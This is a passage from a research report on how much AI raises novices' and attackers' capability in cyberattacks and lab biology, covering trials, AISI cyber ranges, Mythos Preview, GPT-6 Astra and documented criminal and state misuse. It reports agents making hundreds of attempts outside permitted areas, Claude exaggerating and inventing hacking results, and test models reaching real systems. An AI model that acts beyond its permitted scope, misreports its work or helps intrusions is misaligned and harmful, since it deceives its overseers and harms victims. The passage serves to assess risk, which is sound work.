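RAND published its trial in late May 2026, more than nine months after the newest models in it came out. AISI measures the length of a cyber task by how long it takes a human expert. In February, it had estimated that the length of tasks leading models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, the length would have roughly quadrupled between the models' release and the trial's publication. AISI had earlier estimated a doubling every eight months, and newer models have improved faster than even the 4.7-month estimate. By December 2026, two OpenAI models had completed the hardest cyber range AISI had built, as Kovacs (2026) reports in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*.

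The delay is hard to avoid, because researchers have to recruit people, train them and follow them for weeks. According to METR (2026), one large biology trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. METR argues that trials could be faster now that researchers have learned how to run them. It also argues that the money is less of an obstacle than it sounds, since one leading set of biology test questions cost $2.9 million.

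Making a trial more rigorous usually makes it larger and slower. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that new causal claims meet a strict threshold: chance alone would produce a result at least as strong less than 0.5% of the time, rather than the usual 5%. In the invented example where novices' success rate rises from 20% to 38%, the stricter threshold would increase the number of participants needed from about 100 to about 170 per group. The paper also advises researchers to keep the same model version throughout, which protects the comparison but means the model is old by the end of the trial.

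The comparison group also changes, because fewer and fewer people have never used AI. Some of its members may use AI secretly, which would make the measured benefit too small. Others may have learned from AI before the trial began.

An old trial is still useful if the reason for its result is likely to last. RAND found that chatbots mostly helped people get started, which reflects how people learn and so may hold for other chatbots. The finding that people could not complete the harder chains no longer holds, because it depended on what the models of 2025 could do.

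### Attacks with nobody watching

RAND's challenges had no security team trying to detect or shut out the intruder. Sperisen and colleagues argue that future tests need such defenders, and that leaving them out also ignores how AI helps the defence. Tests with defenders are more complicated and expensive, and their results depend on how good the defenders are, since a model that fails against an excellent team might succeed against most small companies.

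The lack of defenders could matter especially for novices. An expert can work quietly and recognise signs of being noticed, whereas a novice may not know what the agent is doing. In Yu and colleagues' trial, people using the agent made 505 attempts on systems outside the permitted area, compared with eight by people without it. Four participants accounted for most of the 505, but 15 of the 20 AI users made at least one. Criminals have no permitted area to respect, but these attempts show how easily an agent can do things its user did not ask for. Unnecessary activity gives a defender more chances to notice an intruder.

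However, many real organisations have no one watching closely for attacks. *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that a beginner's agents broke into 14 companies, although the beginner made serious mistakes. One case cannot show how often beginners fail, but it does show that they can succeed against real companies, not only in tests without defenders.

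### Why laboratory work is different

An AI agent can carry out a network attack for someone because every step happens on a computer. Biology is a useful comparison because laboratory work still has to be done by hand. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use leading AI models.

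Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The models ran without their usual safety filters, so refusals were probably less of an obstacle than in RAND's trial. As in that trial, AI seemed to help people get started. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the step, but the group was not more likely to finish.

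The trial had little chance of detecting a moderate benefit, because so few people succeeded. The researchers had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. At the success rate they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, from 6.6% to about 12%. When they pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A very large benefit is therefore unlikely, but a modest one is quite possible.

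Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that they needed to see the work done. But poor technique was only part of the problem. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) examined the AI group's conversations and notebooks for one of the core tasks. The task began with choosing materials, which people could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 people as choosing correctly, of whom 12 (21%) succeeded. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used both the right materials and the right method, so the success rate among people with a workable plan was 41%.

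Wrong advice from the models contributed to many of the bad plans, and the reanalysis found that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. A repeat of the trial might show a larger benefit from AI. But most people with a workable plan still failed, and better advice alone may not change that.

AI has clearer benefits for biology tasks that people do entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to models raised novices' accuracy about 3.4-fold, from about 5% to over 17%. The paper describes them as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure compares the odds of a correct answer. Earlier models had helped less. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares studies of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, lists three from 2024 that found no significant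 benefit and a later trial in which Claude Opus 4 improved results 2.53-fold.

Easier access to knowledge therefore does not always make a known procedure easy to carry out. A model that explains a step in a cyberattack can often perform it too, and can repeat it on another target for a few dollars. Laboratory work still requires each new person to learn the physical skills and obtain the equipment, although Hong and colleagues gave their participants a fully equipped laboratory.

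AISI's findings are less reassuring about the physical barrier. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that in AISI's studies, non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus as those with only the internet. AISI also found that novices with a model could succeed at difficult laboratory tasks. Writing a plan is the part of the job most like computer work, so a large gain there fits the other results. The laboratory result is harder to interpret without knowing how many of those novices would have succeeded with only the internet.

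## Can general-purpose models create new attacks?

In 2026, general-purpose models found thousands of unpublished flaws, wrote working exploits for some of them, and broke into a test network that its designers had tried hard to secure, all without starting from somebody else's attack. These results are the best evidence that AI does more than make existing attacks cheaper to adapt, though how much they prove depends on what counts as a new attack.

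### Three kinds of novelty

Programmers have been making the same types of mistake for decades. If the clinics' booking program contains one that nobody has noticed, whoever finds it has found a new flaw of a familiar type.

An attacker can also combine known techniques in a way nobody has before. For example, two weaknesses in the booking program might each be too minor to bother fixing, but together expose every patient's records.

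A new technique is an attack method that nobody has used before against any program. It can do more damage than a single new flaw because it may work on many products that their makers believed were safe.

All of this counts as building, so a model could build many attacks without inventing a technique, and most human attackers never invent one either.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, a commentary from the US think tank CSIS, says the company reported that, without human help, the model had found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and web browser and had combined several flaws into single attacks. The flaws and combinations were new, but neither requires a new technique. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes an earlier jump in this ability in February, when Anthropic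 released Claude Opus 4.6.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag challenges. No model could complete a challenge at that level before April 2025.

AISI also used a cyber range called The Last Ones, which simulates an attack on a company network from the first exploration to full control. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts and completing an average of 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6 had the next highest average, at 16. A later version of Mythos Preview finished in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. With so few attempts, the difference between three and six could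 easily be chance.

The later version also completed Cooling Tower, a range that simulates an industrial control system, in three of ten attempts. The first version had got stuck in the range's ordinary IT sections, so AISI did not conclude from its failure that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

Results on The Last Ones are weak evidence that models can create new attacks, because AISI had planted a route through the network for them to find. The range also had no active defenders, and there was no penalty for setting off alerts. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them. Linking dozens of steps without help shows persistence and planning more than invention, though it is a real advance.

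Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported in May, a month after the model's release, that the early fears looked exaggerated to some security specialists. But a quiet month was poor evidence about the model's abilities, because Anthropic had given it only to selected partners, who were using it for defence. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) raises a more relevant objection, based on the experience of early users. If people have to direct the model and check its work, their wages are part of the cost of building an attack.

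### Exploiting flaws and finding them

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) reviews the public evidence on Mythos Preview and concludes that the model was a major advance in writing exploits, but that its practical advantage in finding flaws was unclear.

To measure exploit writing, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 scored about three months ahead. Much of Mythos Preview's lead over the trend came from four benchmarks. Two of them, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, start from known flaws, so part of the lead was in adaptation.

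No benchmark could still separate the best models at finding flaws in source code. Epoch AI therefore counted the serious flaws that 21 organisations had recorded. The count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May, or 2.4 and 3.6 times the baseline. But these numbers depend on how much people searched as well as on how good the model was:

flaws found = money spent on searching × flaws found per dollar.

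Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in model credits through Project Glasswing. If spending on searches also rose 3.6-fold, an older model might have produced the same increase.

Earlier models may have been nearly as good. The start-up AISLE reported that even some small open-weight models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased, although recognising a flaw is easier when someone has already found it. In the code library curl, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model did better than earlier tools. But experts and AI tools had already searched curl so thoroughly that it may have had few flaws left to find.

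Epoch AI questions how much Mythos Preview improved on its predecessors, mainly because earlier models could already find new flaws. Its doubt therefore does not support the view that models only adapt attacks.

The models improved more clearly at telling real flaws from false alarms and serious flaws from minor ones. This saves labour, since people had to check every report in the 2025 test on browser extensions.

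Companies that used Mythos Preview reported new flaws and new combinations of flaws. Mozilla considered it as good as elite security researchers, but said it had not found a new class of flaw. The internet company Cloudflare and the security company Palo Alto Networks reported that the model could combine minor flaws into a serious attack. Palo Alto Networks also said that leading models, including OpenAI's, had done the equivalent of a year's penetration testing in under three weeks.

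### The surge in new flaws

The number of newly found flaws kept growing. By November, large technology companies were fixing hundreds in a single update, and the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than 1,000 in a month. Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gave these figures in a speech reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). He said AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever.

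Finding a flaw takes the same work whether the goal is to fix it or exploit it. RAND's pre-AI estimate was 30 days to find each flaw, more than half the labour in a zero-day exploit. Attackers with a comparable model could save much of that time, although officials had not yet seen attacks rise in line with the number of flaws.

Horne warned of a possible unprecedented rise in incidents because long-tolerated flaws had become easy to find and exploit on a large scale, "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us". NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) also expects AI to make attackers faster and more efficient without fundamentally changing their goals.

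Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found exploitable zero-days in browsers and operating systems by itself. It succeeded on all of the testing company Irregular's challenges in finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 85% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. However, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, which have strong security throughout. Astra was also barely better than Sol at avoiding detection, scoring 52% compared with 51%.

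### The Zero Energy test

On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two models had broken into Zero Energy, a cyber range with stronger security than The Last Ones. The range simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with SpecterOps, a US security company, and the NCSC helped review the design. The designers planted no route through the network, so a model had to find one they had not intended.

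AISI told the models to take control of the company's research systems but not how to do it. They had access to the network, but no login details and no internet connection. AISI's technical report gives the median times and costs, which Zorz (2026) summarises in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
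| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

A twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated infrastructure fault. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the fastest run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. Both models cost roughly $10 to $11 an hour, so GPT-6.2 Astra was cheaper mainly because it finished sooner.

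OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every attempt on this network, while GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, succeeded every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more computing or different instructions, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks.

The 95% confidence interval for GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate on Zero Energy runs from about 74% to 100%. That interval applies only to this network, because all twelve runs attacked the same one. Another hardened network might have no route the model could find.

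AISI says both successful models carried out "original and experimental security research". They formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, combined what they learned from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its ranges before. Zorz describes the models as devising new techniques.

This is better evidence of invention than any count of flaws, but even if a technique is new to AISI's ranges, someone may have used it elsewhere. To show that nobody had, researchers would have to compare it with everything attackers and defenders have done, including work they keep secret.

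AISI also said the result supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating for the models' cyber abilities. One way a model can meet OpenAI's definition of that level is to devise and carry out a new attack strategy against hardened targets, given only a high-level goal.

### What made the test easier

AISI switched off the safeguards that OpenAI uses to limit help with hacking, so the test shows the models' capabilities rather than what an ordinary customer could get them to do.

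A mistake in the set-up also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, so AISI treats the models as having started with a foothold inside the network. The result is therefore much weaker evidence about breaking into a hardened network from outside than about taking control of one from within. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines, but no security team to notice an intruder and respond. Such a team would have 15.4 hours to do so in a median run, and Irregular's results suggest that GPT-6 Astra was not much better than its predecessor at staying hidden. The NCSC also thought attacks by these models would probably be detectable, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

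AISI turned off some of Windows' built-in protections because they did not work well in the simulation. The software also lacked updates from September onwards. A flaw that a model discovered for itself in November could therefore already have been public, in which case the attack would not have been new.

The network was small, with no cloud systems or real users. This could have made the task easier, because there was less to search, or harder, because there were fewer ways in. Many real companies have old, neglected systems, but Zero Energy had none.

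AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", because better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guide could all improve the results. The NCSC thinks it possible, and perhaps likely, that the latest models could compromise some British companies' networks, particularly those that do not meet its security standards. It does not think the test proves that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

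Irregular's and AISI's findings about hardened targets don't necessarily conflict. "Hardened" has no fixed meaning, and the head start or the missing protections in AISI's test may explain why GPT-6 Astra succeeded on that test but not on Irregular's.

### When a new attack costs $168

AISI did not estimate how long a human team would take on Zero Energy, so the test does not show exactly how much cheaper the model was. But at the $50 hourly wage that Fang and colleagues used, $168 would pay for less than three and a half hours of an expert's work.

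Each run started from nothing, so each one paid the full cost of working out an attack. If real networks were as cheap to attack, an attacker would not need to adapt an old attack at all. The attacker could build a new one for every target, and the total cost would be

*C*(*N*) = *N*(*B* + *r*),

where *N* is the number of targets, *B* the build cost and *r* the running cost per target. At $168 each, 100 attacks would cost $16,800 in model fees, which is less than RAND's minimum estimate of $30,000 for one zero-day exploit. An attack on 100,000 targets would cost $16.8 million, so mass attackers would still have a strong reason to build once and reuse the result. Very cheap building would matter most to attackers with a limited number of valuable targets, such as ransomware gangs and spy agencies.

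These fees are for an easier setting than most real attacks. They don't cover getting into the network, avoiding its defenders or turning access into money.

### Longer tasks

The security tasks that models can complete have also quickly grown longer. Peters (2025) reports in *Extending cyber task horizons* that in June 2025, the best models succeeded half the time on tasks that take human experts six minutes, and that this length was doubling about every five months.

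The safety firm Lyptus Research later tested newer models with help from ten professional security experts. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the length of tasks that models could complete had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex succeeded half the time on tasks that took experts about three hours.

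Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did much better than expected from AISI's 4.7-month doubling time, but AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* says it is unclear whether they represent a new, faster trend.

The task lengths depend heavily on the method. Going from six minutes to three hours takes about five doublings, or two years at Peters' rate, but Opus 4.6 came out only eight months after June 2025. Peters allowed the models one attempt at each task, which may explain part of the gap. The recent doubling times are more consistent, at roughly five to six months in both studies.

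Task length is also a poor measure of novelty, since a long task can consist entirely of familiar steps. It does not predict well when models will find zero-days either. RAND's 52 days of work on each exploit amount to roughly 300 working hours. If task length started at three hours in February 2026 and doubled every 5.7 months, it would not reach 300 hours until 2029, but Anthropic reported zero-days from Mythos Preview within two months of that starting point.

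Some of those flaws may have been easier than the ones RAND studied. A search for flaws can also be split into many short attempts, and only one has to succeed. Models can do much more when they are allowed to process more tokens, which are words or parts of words. AISI's trend is based on runs limited to 2.5 million tokens, whereas the median GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million.

### Building or recombining?

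These results may mean that models now build attacks much as human researchers do, or that they recombine public knowledge very well without adding anything new.

Some of the evidence fits the view that models recombine known techniques. Mozilla saw no new class of flaw. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench but only 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The older flaws may have been easier because information about them was in the model's training data. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that when models reached real systems during safety tests in the summer of 2026, most got in by basic means such as exposed login details.

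This evidence does not rule out that models can build new attacks. A score of 39% on recent flaws is hard to explain by memorization alone. A model's use of an exposed password shows only that an easy way in was available, and a skilled human attacker would probably use it too.

Recombination and building also overlap. Human researchers rely on public knowledge, and someone who finds a zero-day by applying a well-known idea has still built an attack. If recombining known ideas is enough to produce zero-days in every major browser, then it lowers the cost of building. The two readings disagree mainly about new techniques, where the evidence is much thinner:

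| What is new | Evidence that models can produce it | What can still protect a victim |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw of a familiar type | Strong: zero-days in major browsers and operating systems | General protections against that type of flaw |
| A combination of known techniques | Strong: company reports on Mythos Preview | Blocking any essential step |
| A technique | Limited: mainly AISI's account of Zero Energy | Limiting access, detecting intruders and keeping backups |

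The first clinic to lose its patients' records suffers the same harm whether or not the model invented anything. If the flaw is a zero-day, the clinic could not have installed a patch, because none existed yet.

The distinction matters more to future targets. When someone finds a familiar type of flaw in the booking program, its maker can usually fix it and look for the same mistake elsewhere. A new attack technique may force many companies to redesign their products, and their customers could remain exposed in the meantime.

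The NCSC's advice after the Zero Energy test covers both known and new attacks. The NCSC wants organisations to install patches within hours, which helps only against known flaws. It also wants them to take unnecessary systems off the internet and watch the rest for intruders, which can help even if nobody has seen the attack before. It expects open-weight models to reach a comparable level during 2027, and attackers could then use one without a developer's permission.

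## What have real attackers used AI for?

Most of the attackers caught using AI had it carry out familiar attacks, faster and against more victims. In 2026, a few also used it to build attacks on unpublished flaws. Most details come from AI companies' reports on misuse of their own models.

### Two campaigns in 2025

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used the company's Claude model to steal data from organisations and threaten to publish it. The campaign may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The criminal demanded ransoms of between $75,000 and $500,000, and in a few cases more.

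Much of Claude's work was tailoring the attack to each victim. It read the victim's stolen financial records to work out how much to demand, then wrote a ransom note that quoted those figures and made threats specific to the victim's industry. Carlini and colleagues had predicted this kind of individually priced extortion. Claude also disguised a known program so that security software would miss it, and wrote some new code to do the same job, though the attack itself was not new.

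Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) described a Chinese state-sponsored group that had targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies and government agencies, and got into a handful of them. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work by itself, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

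In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its work. At that rate, one person could review the same stage for all 30 targets in one to five hours.

If people did only 10–20% of the work, the campaign needed between a tenth and a fifth of the usual human labour, assuming the total amount of work stayed the same, which may not be true. Anthropic based its estimate on the speed and pattern of Claude's activity and did not compare the campaign with one run by people. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that did not work, so the attackers had to check its results.

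The group relied overwhelmingly on common open-source security tools. The software it wrote mainly connected those tools to Claude. A month earlier, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (OpenAI, 2025) had similarly found no evidence that OpenAI's models had given attackers new tactics or offensive capabilities.

### North Korea's remote workers

North Korean workers use false identities to get remote jobs at Western technology companies, which earns money for their government despite sanctions. CSIS reports that the workers now use AI at every stage, from creating fake photographs and disguising their faces in video interviews to doing the work itself, sometimes in three or four jobs at once.

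These workers used to need extensive technical training. Anthropic found that the ones using Claude seemed unable to do basic technical tasks or communicate professionally without it. AI lets less qualified people commit an existing type of fraud and makes it easier to tailor each application to the employer.

CSIS says the operations brought in about $2.02 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025. That figure probably includes cryptocurrency North Korea stole as well as wages, because wages alone would require more than 13,000 full-time salaries of $150,000 a year.

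### Faster adaptation in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. The company concludes that the attacks were familiar but their economics had changed. It selected the most notable cases, so they do not show how common each kind of misuse is.

One Russian-speaking criminal found a way into an AI company, then tried similar methods on about 30 AI companies in roughly four days, making small changes for each. In the cost formula, that is one build cost and about 30 small adaptation costs. The criminal was trying to reach an unreleased Claude model but never did.

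A Russian espionage group used AI agents to adapt its attacks to defences. The agents checked whether security products detected the group's malware and, if so, rebuilt it until it went undetected. Before AI, mass attackers could already automate small changes to disguise their malware, but spies with custom-made malware had to pay for skilled work each time defenders learned to recognise it. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe.

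Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters usually got in with stolen login details, so they needed no exploit. AI helped them more after the break-in, when they had to find valuable data in systems they often did not understand. In one case, they went from a single stolen login to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, they broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers.

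Some attackers also stole API keys, the codes that give paying customers access to a model, and ran their attacks at the customers' expense. One campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen keys. For these attackers, the model fees measured in laboratory tests may not matter.

| Case | Reported scale | What the attackers reused | What AI helped them adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data extortion, 2025 | At least 17 organisations | A known program | The program's disguise and each ransom demand |
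| Chinese espionage, 2025 | About 30 targets, a handful breached | Open-source security tools | The attack on each network |
| North Korean job fraud | Up to four jobs per worker | False identities | Applications, interviews and daily work |
| Attacks on AI companies, 2026 | About 30 companies in four days | One way in | Small changes for each company |
| Russian espionage, 2026 | More than 20 targets | The group's own malicious software | The software, after each detection |
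| ShinyHunters affiliates, 2026 | About 200 customers of one provider | Stolen login details | The search through each victim's systems |

Google's reports show how quickly attackers took up agents. In February 2026, Google said attackers were only beginning to show interest in them. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* describes a case from Google's September report in which attackers used agents to plan, build and run a mass theft of login details in under six hours. Markovic (2026) reports in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* that by November, Google had found an attack system that exploited already patched flaws without human input. The system was adapting published flaws into attacks, which agents had already done cheaply in tests.

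Other attackers still did much of the thinking themselves. CSIS describes how one capable person breached nine Mexican government agencies, using two companies' models and directing every stage. It also cites an assessment by the security company CrowdStrike that groups with moderate resources gain most from AI. They know enough to check a model's work but previously lacked the staff to attack on a large scale.

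OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) mainly covers romance scams, other fraud and covert political influence. These activities also involve more tailoring than technical invention.

### Has anyone attacked with a flaw that AI found?

To confirm such an attack, investigators would need to show that the flaw was previously unknown, that AI found it, and that someone used it on a real target. Several cases come close to meeting all three conditions.

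In May 2026, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described criminals who planned to exploit an unknown flaw in a popular system administration tool on a mass scale. Their exploit got around the tool's second identity check, but they still needed a valid password. Google alerted the tool's maker and believes this may have prevented the attack. The maker has since issued a patch, and the criminals' own errors had probably hindered the exploit anyway, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

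Google has "high confidence" that an AI model helped both to find the flaw and to write the exploit. The code contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score, which are typical of AI. This is good evidence that a model wrote the code, but a person could have found the flaw and then asked a model for an exploit. There is weaker evidence that a model also helped find the flaw, which was an error in the program's logic. Older automated tools tend to miss such errors, while language models are good at spotting them.

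The strongest evidence of attackers using AI to discover flaws comes from Anthropic's 2026 report, which describes a Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates. The group had Claude search for flaws around the clock, and in its own laboratory it confirmed several previously unknown ones in a major security product. A separate search of network equipment produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. At RAND's pre-AI estimate of 30 days per flaw, one researcher would have needed about a year to find a dozen, although some of the group's finds may have been false alarms.

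The same group developed exploits for several types of network and security equipment, and tried to break into those types of equipment at government organisations. Anthropic does not say whether these attempts used the new flaws or whether they worked.

A French-speaking hacker with political motives used an undocumented flaw in common website software against real targets. Claude helped write the exploit, which worked on at least four sites, but Anthropic does not say who found the flaw. The hacker's campaign against European political parties, media and think tanks got into at least 14 of 42 targets.

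| Case | Was the flaw unknown? | Did AI find it? | Did anyone use it on a real target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese espionage, 2025 | Not stated | Yes | Yes |
| Criminals' planned mass attack, 2026 | Yes | Probably | Possibly not |
| Chinese-speaking group, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Not stated |
| Hacktivist, 2026 | Yes | Not stated | Yes |
| OpenAI's agents under evaluation, July 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

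Only the attack by OpenAI's agents clearly meets all three conditions, and no human attacker was directing it. None of the other reports confirms that a person broke into a real target using an unknown flaw that AI had found. Each leaves a different detail unconfirmed, because investigators have not established it or have not published it. These gaps do not suggest that attackers are incapable of such an attack with AI.

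Anthropic also found no malicious cyber activity on its strongest models, Fable and Mythos. The attackers in its report used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, so the cases provide little evidence of what attackers could do with the most capable systems.

### The rise in autumn 2026

On 22 September, Martin reported that nobody had yet seen attacks rise in line with the record number of patches. Eight days later, Google's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concluded that AI was measurably changing how fast people find and exploit flaws.

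On 24 November the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that agents running on freely available attack software had hit organisations in several sectors. Developers had built the software to test defences, but attackers combined it with cheap open-weight models or with illegally resold access to commercial ones.

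None of the weaknesses the attackers exploited was "new or novel", according to the agency, and the software gave a typical attacker no new capability. It was faster, more thorough and cheaper than a human attacker, and it learned more quickly from failure. The NCSC said that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

This increase may be due more to attacks becoming cheaper to run than to their becoming cheaper to build or adapt. Finding suitable targets is part of the cost of running an attack, and the NCSC's examples are weaknesses that attackers had never come across. Attackers can now find a forgotten access key in minutes, when it might once have gone unnoticed for years. Those who find one have no exploit to build and little to adapt, at least until they have broken in.

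Figures from Japan suggest a much steeper rise. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that the country's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. The daily rate was nearly eight times as high, if not higher. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but they are not counted separately. A single break-in at a shared supplier can also lead many organisations to file reports, so attacks may have risen less than reports.

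On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek. The warning supports the NCSC's timing but does not show how many of the attacks would have happened without AI.

The same problem affects an earlier statistic from CrowdStrike, which counted 89% more attacks by "AI-enabled" adversaries in 2025 than in 2024, according to CSIS. If a busy criminal group starts using a chatbot to draft its emails, all its attacks could enter the count, even if it attacks no more often than before.

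### Models that broke into real systems during tests

During tests in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta entered real systems, mostly by basic means such as exposed login details. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the testers had told Claude it was in a simulation, but a set-up mistake had connected it to the internet.

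The models' use of exposed passwords is weak evidence that they save effort in the way criminals do. A work-averse attacker would also use an exposed password before paying for a new exploit, but the models were trying to complete a test and had no income to weigh against an exploit's cost. An agent that tries many approaches will often succeed with an easy one first because it takes fewer steps.

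AISI's Zero Energy test closed off an easy way in by giving the models no login details, and both successful models turned to original research. A human attacker with such a model might do the same. Removing exposed passwords would still stop the easiest attacks, but attackers might no longer give up or move on to someone else.

### Attacks that the reports could miss

An AI company sees only what people do with its own models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different points in an operation. A criminal could translate fraudulent messages with a commercial chatbot and develop an exploit on an open-weight model that nobody monitors. The chatbot's owner would then see AI being used to adapt the attack, but not to build it.

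Noisy attacks are also easier to catch. The NCSC said the agents behind the autumn attacks were easy to detect, although later versions might be quieter. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 90 of 100 attacks reuse known weaknesses and ten use new exploits. If defenders notice half of the first group but only one in 20 of the second, they will see, on average, 45 attacks that reuse known weaknesses and 0.5 that use new exploits. New exploits would then make up about 1% of the attacks defenders see, though they make up 10% of all attacks. A bias like this would make attackers look less inventive than they are.

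Skilled groups work hard to stay hidden. Google cautions that its count of zero-days covers only the attacks it tracks, so it may miss some. AI could also make these groups harder to identify, because code written by a model lacks the personal habits that help investigators recognise an author. The criminals could easily have removed the clues in the exploit that Google found in May.

Other biases exaggerate what attackers do with AI. Companies tend to publish their most striking cases, and some sell protection against the threats they describe. Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), for example, presents the shift to autonomous attacks alongside the company's own AI security product. Anthropic says its cases are not typical, and it judged how much AI helped without comparing the attackers to similar ones who had no AI.

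The NCSC's finding that nothing was "new or novel" is good evidence about the attacks organisations noticed in autumn 2026, but much weaker evidence about attacks they missed. Before AI, a typical zero-day attack lasted 312 days. If attackers had begun using AI-found zero-days when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, and had stayed hidden that long, the first cases would come to light around February 2027.

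## Does cheaper adaptation cause more damage?

A cheaper attack causes more damage only if the attacker gets into the target, goes unnoticed for long enough, and then steals or breaks something. AI has not made all of these steps equally cheap, and defenders can respond to each of them.

### Between an attack and a loss

The expected loss from a series of attacks is roughly

loss = *n* · *p* · *u* · *m* · *L*.

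Here *n* is the number of targets, *p* is the share that the attacker breaks into, *u* is the share of those break-ins that go unnoticed for long enough, *m* is the share of the unnoticed break-ins that the attacker turns into money or damage, and *L* is the average loss from each of those.

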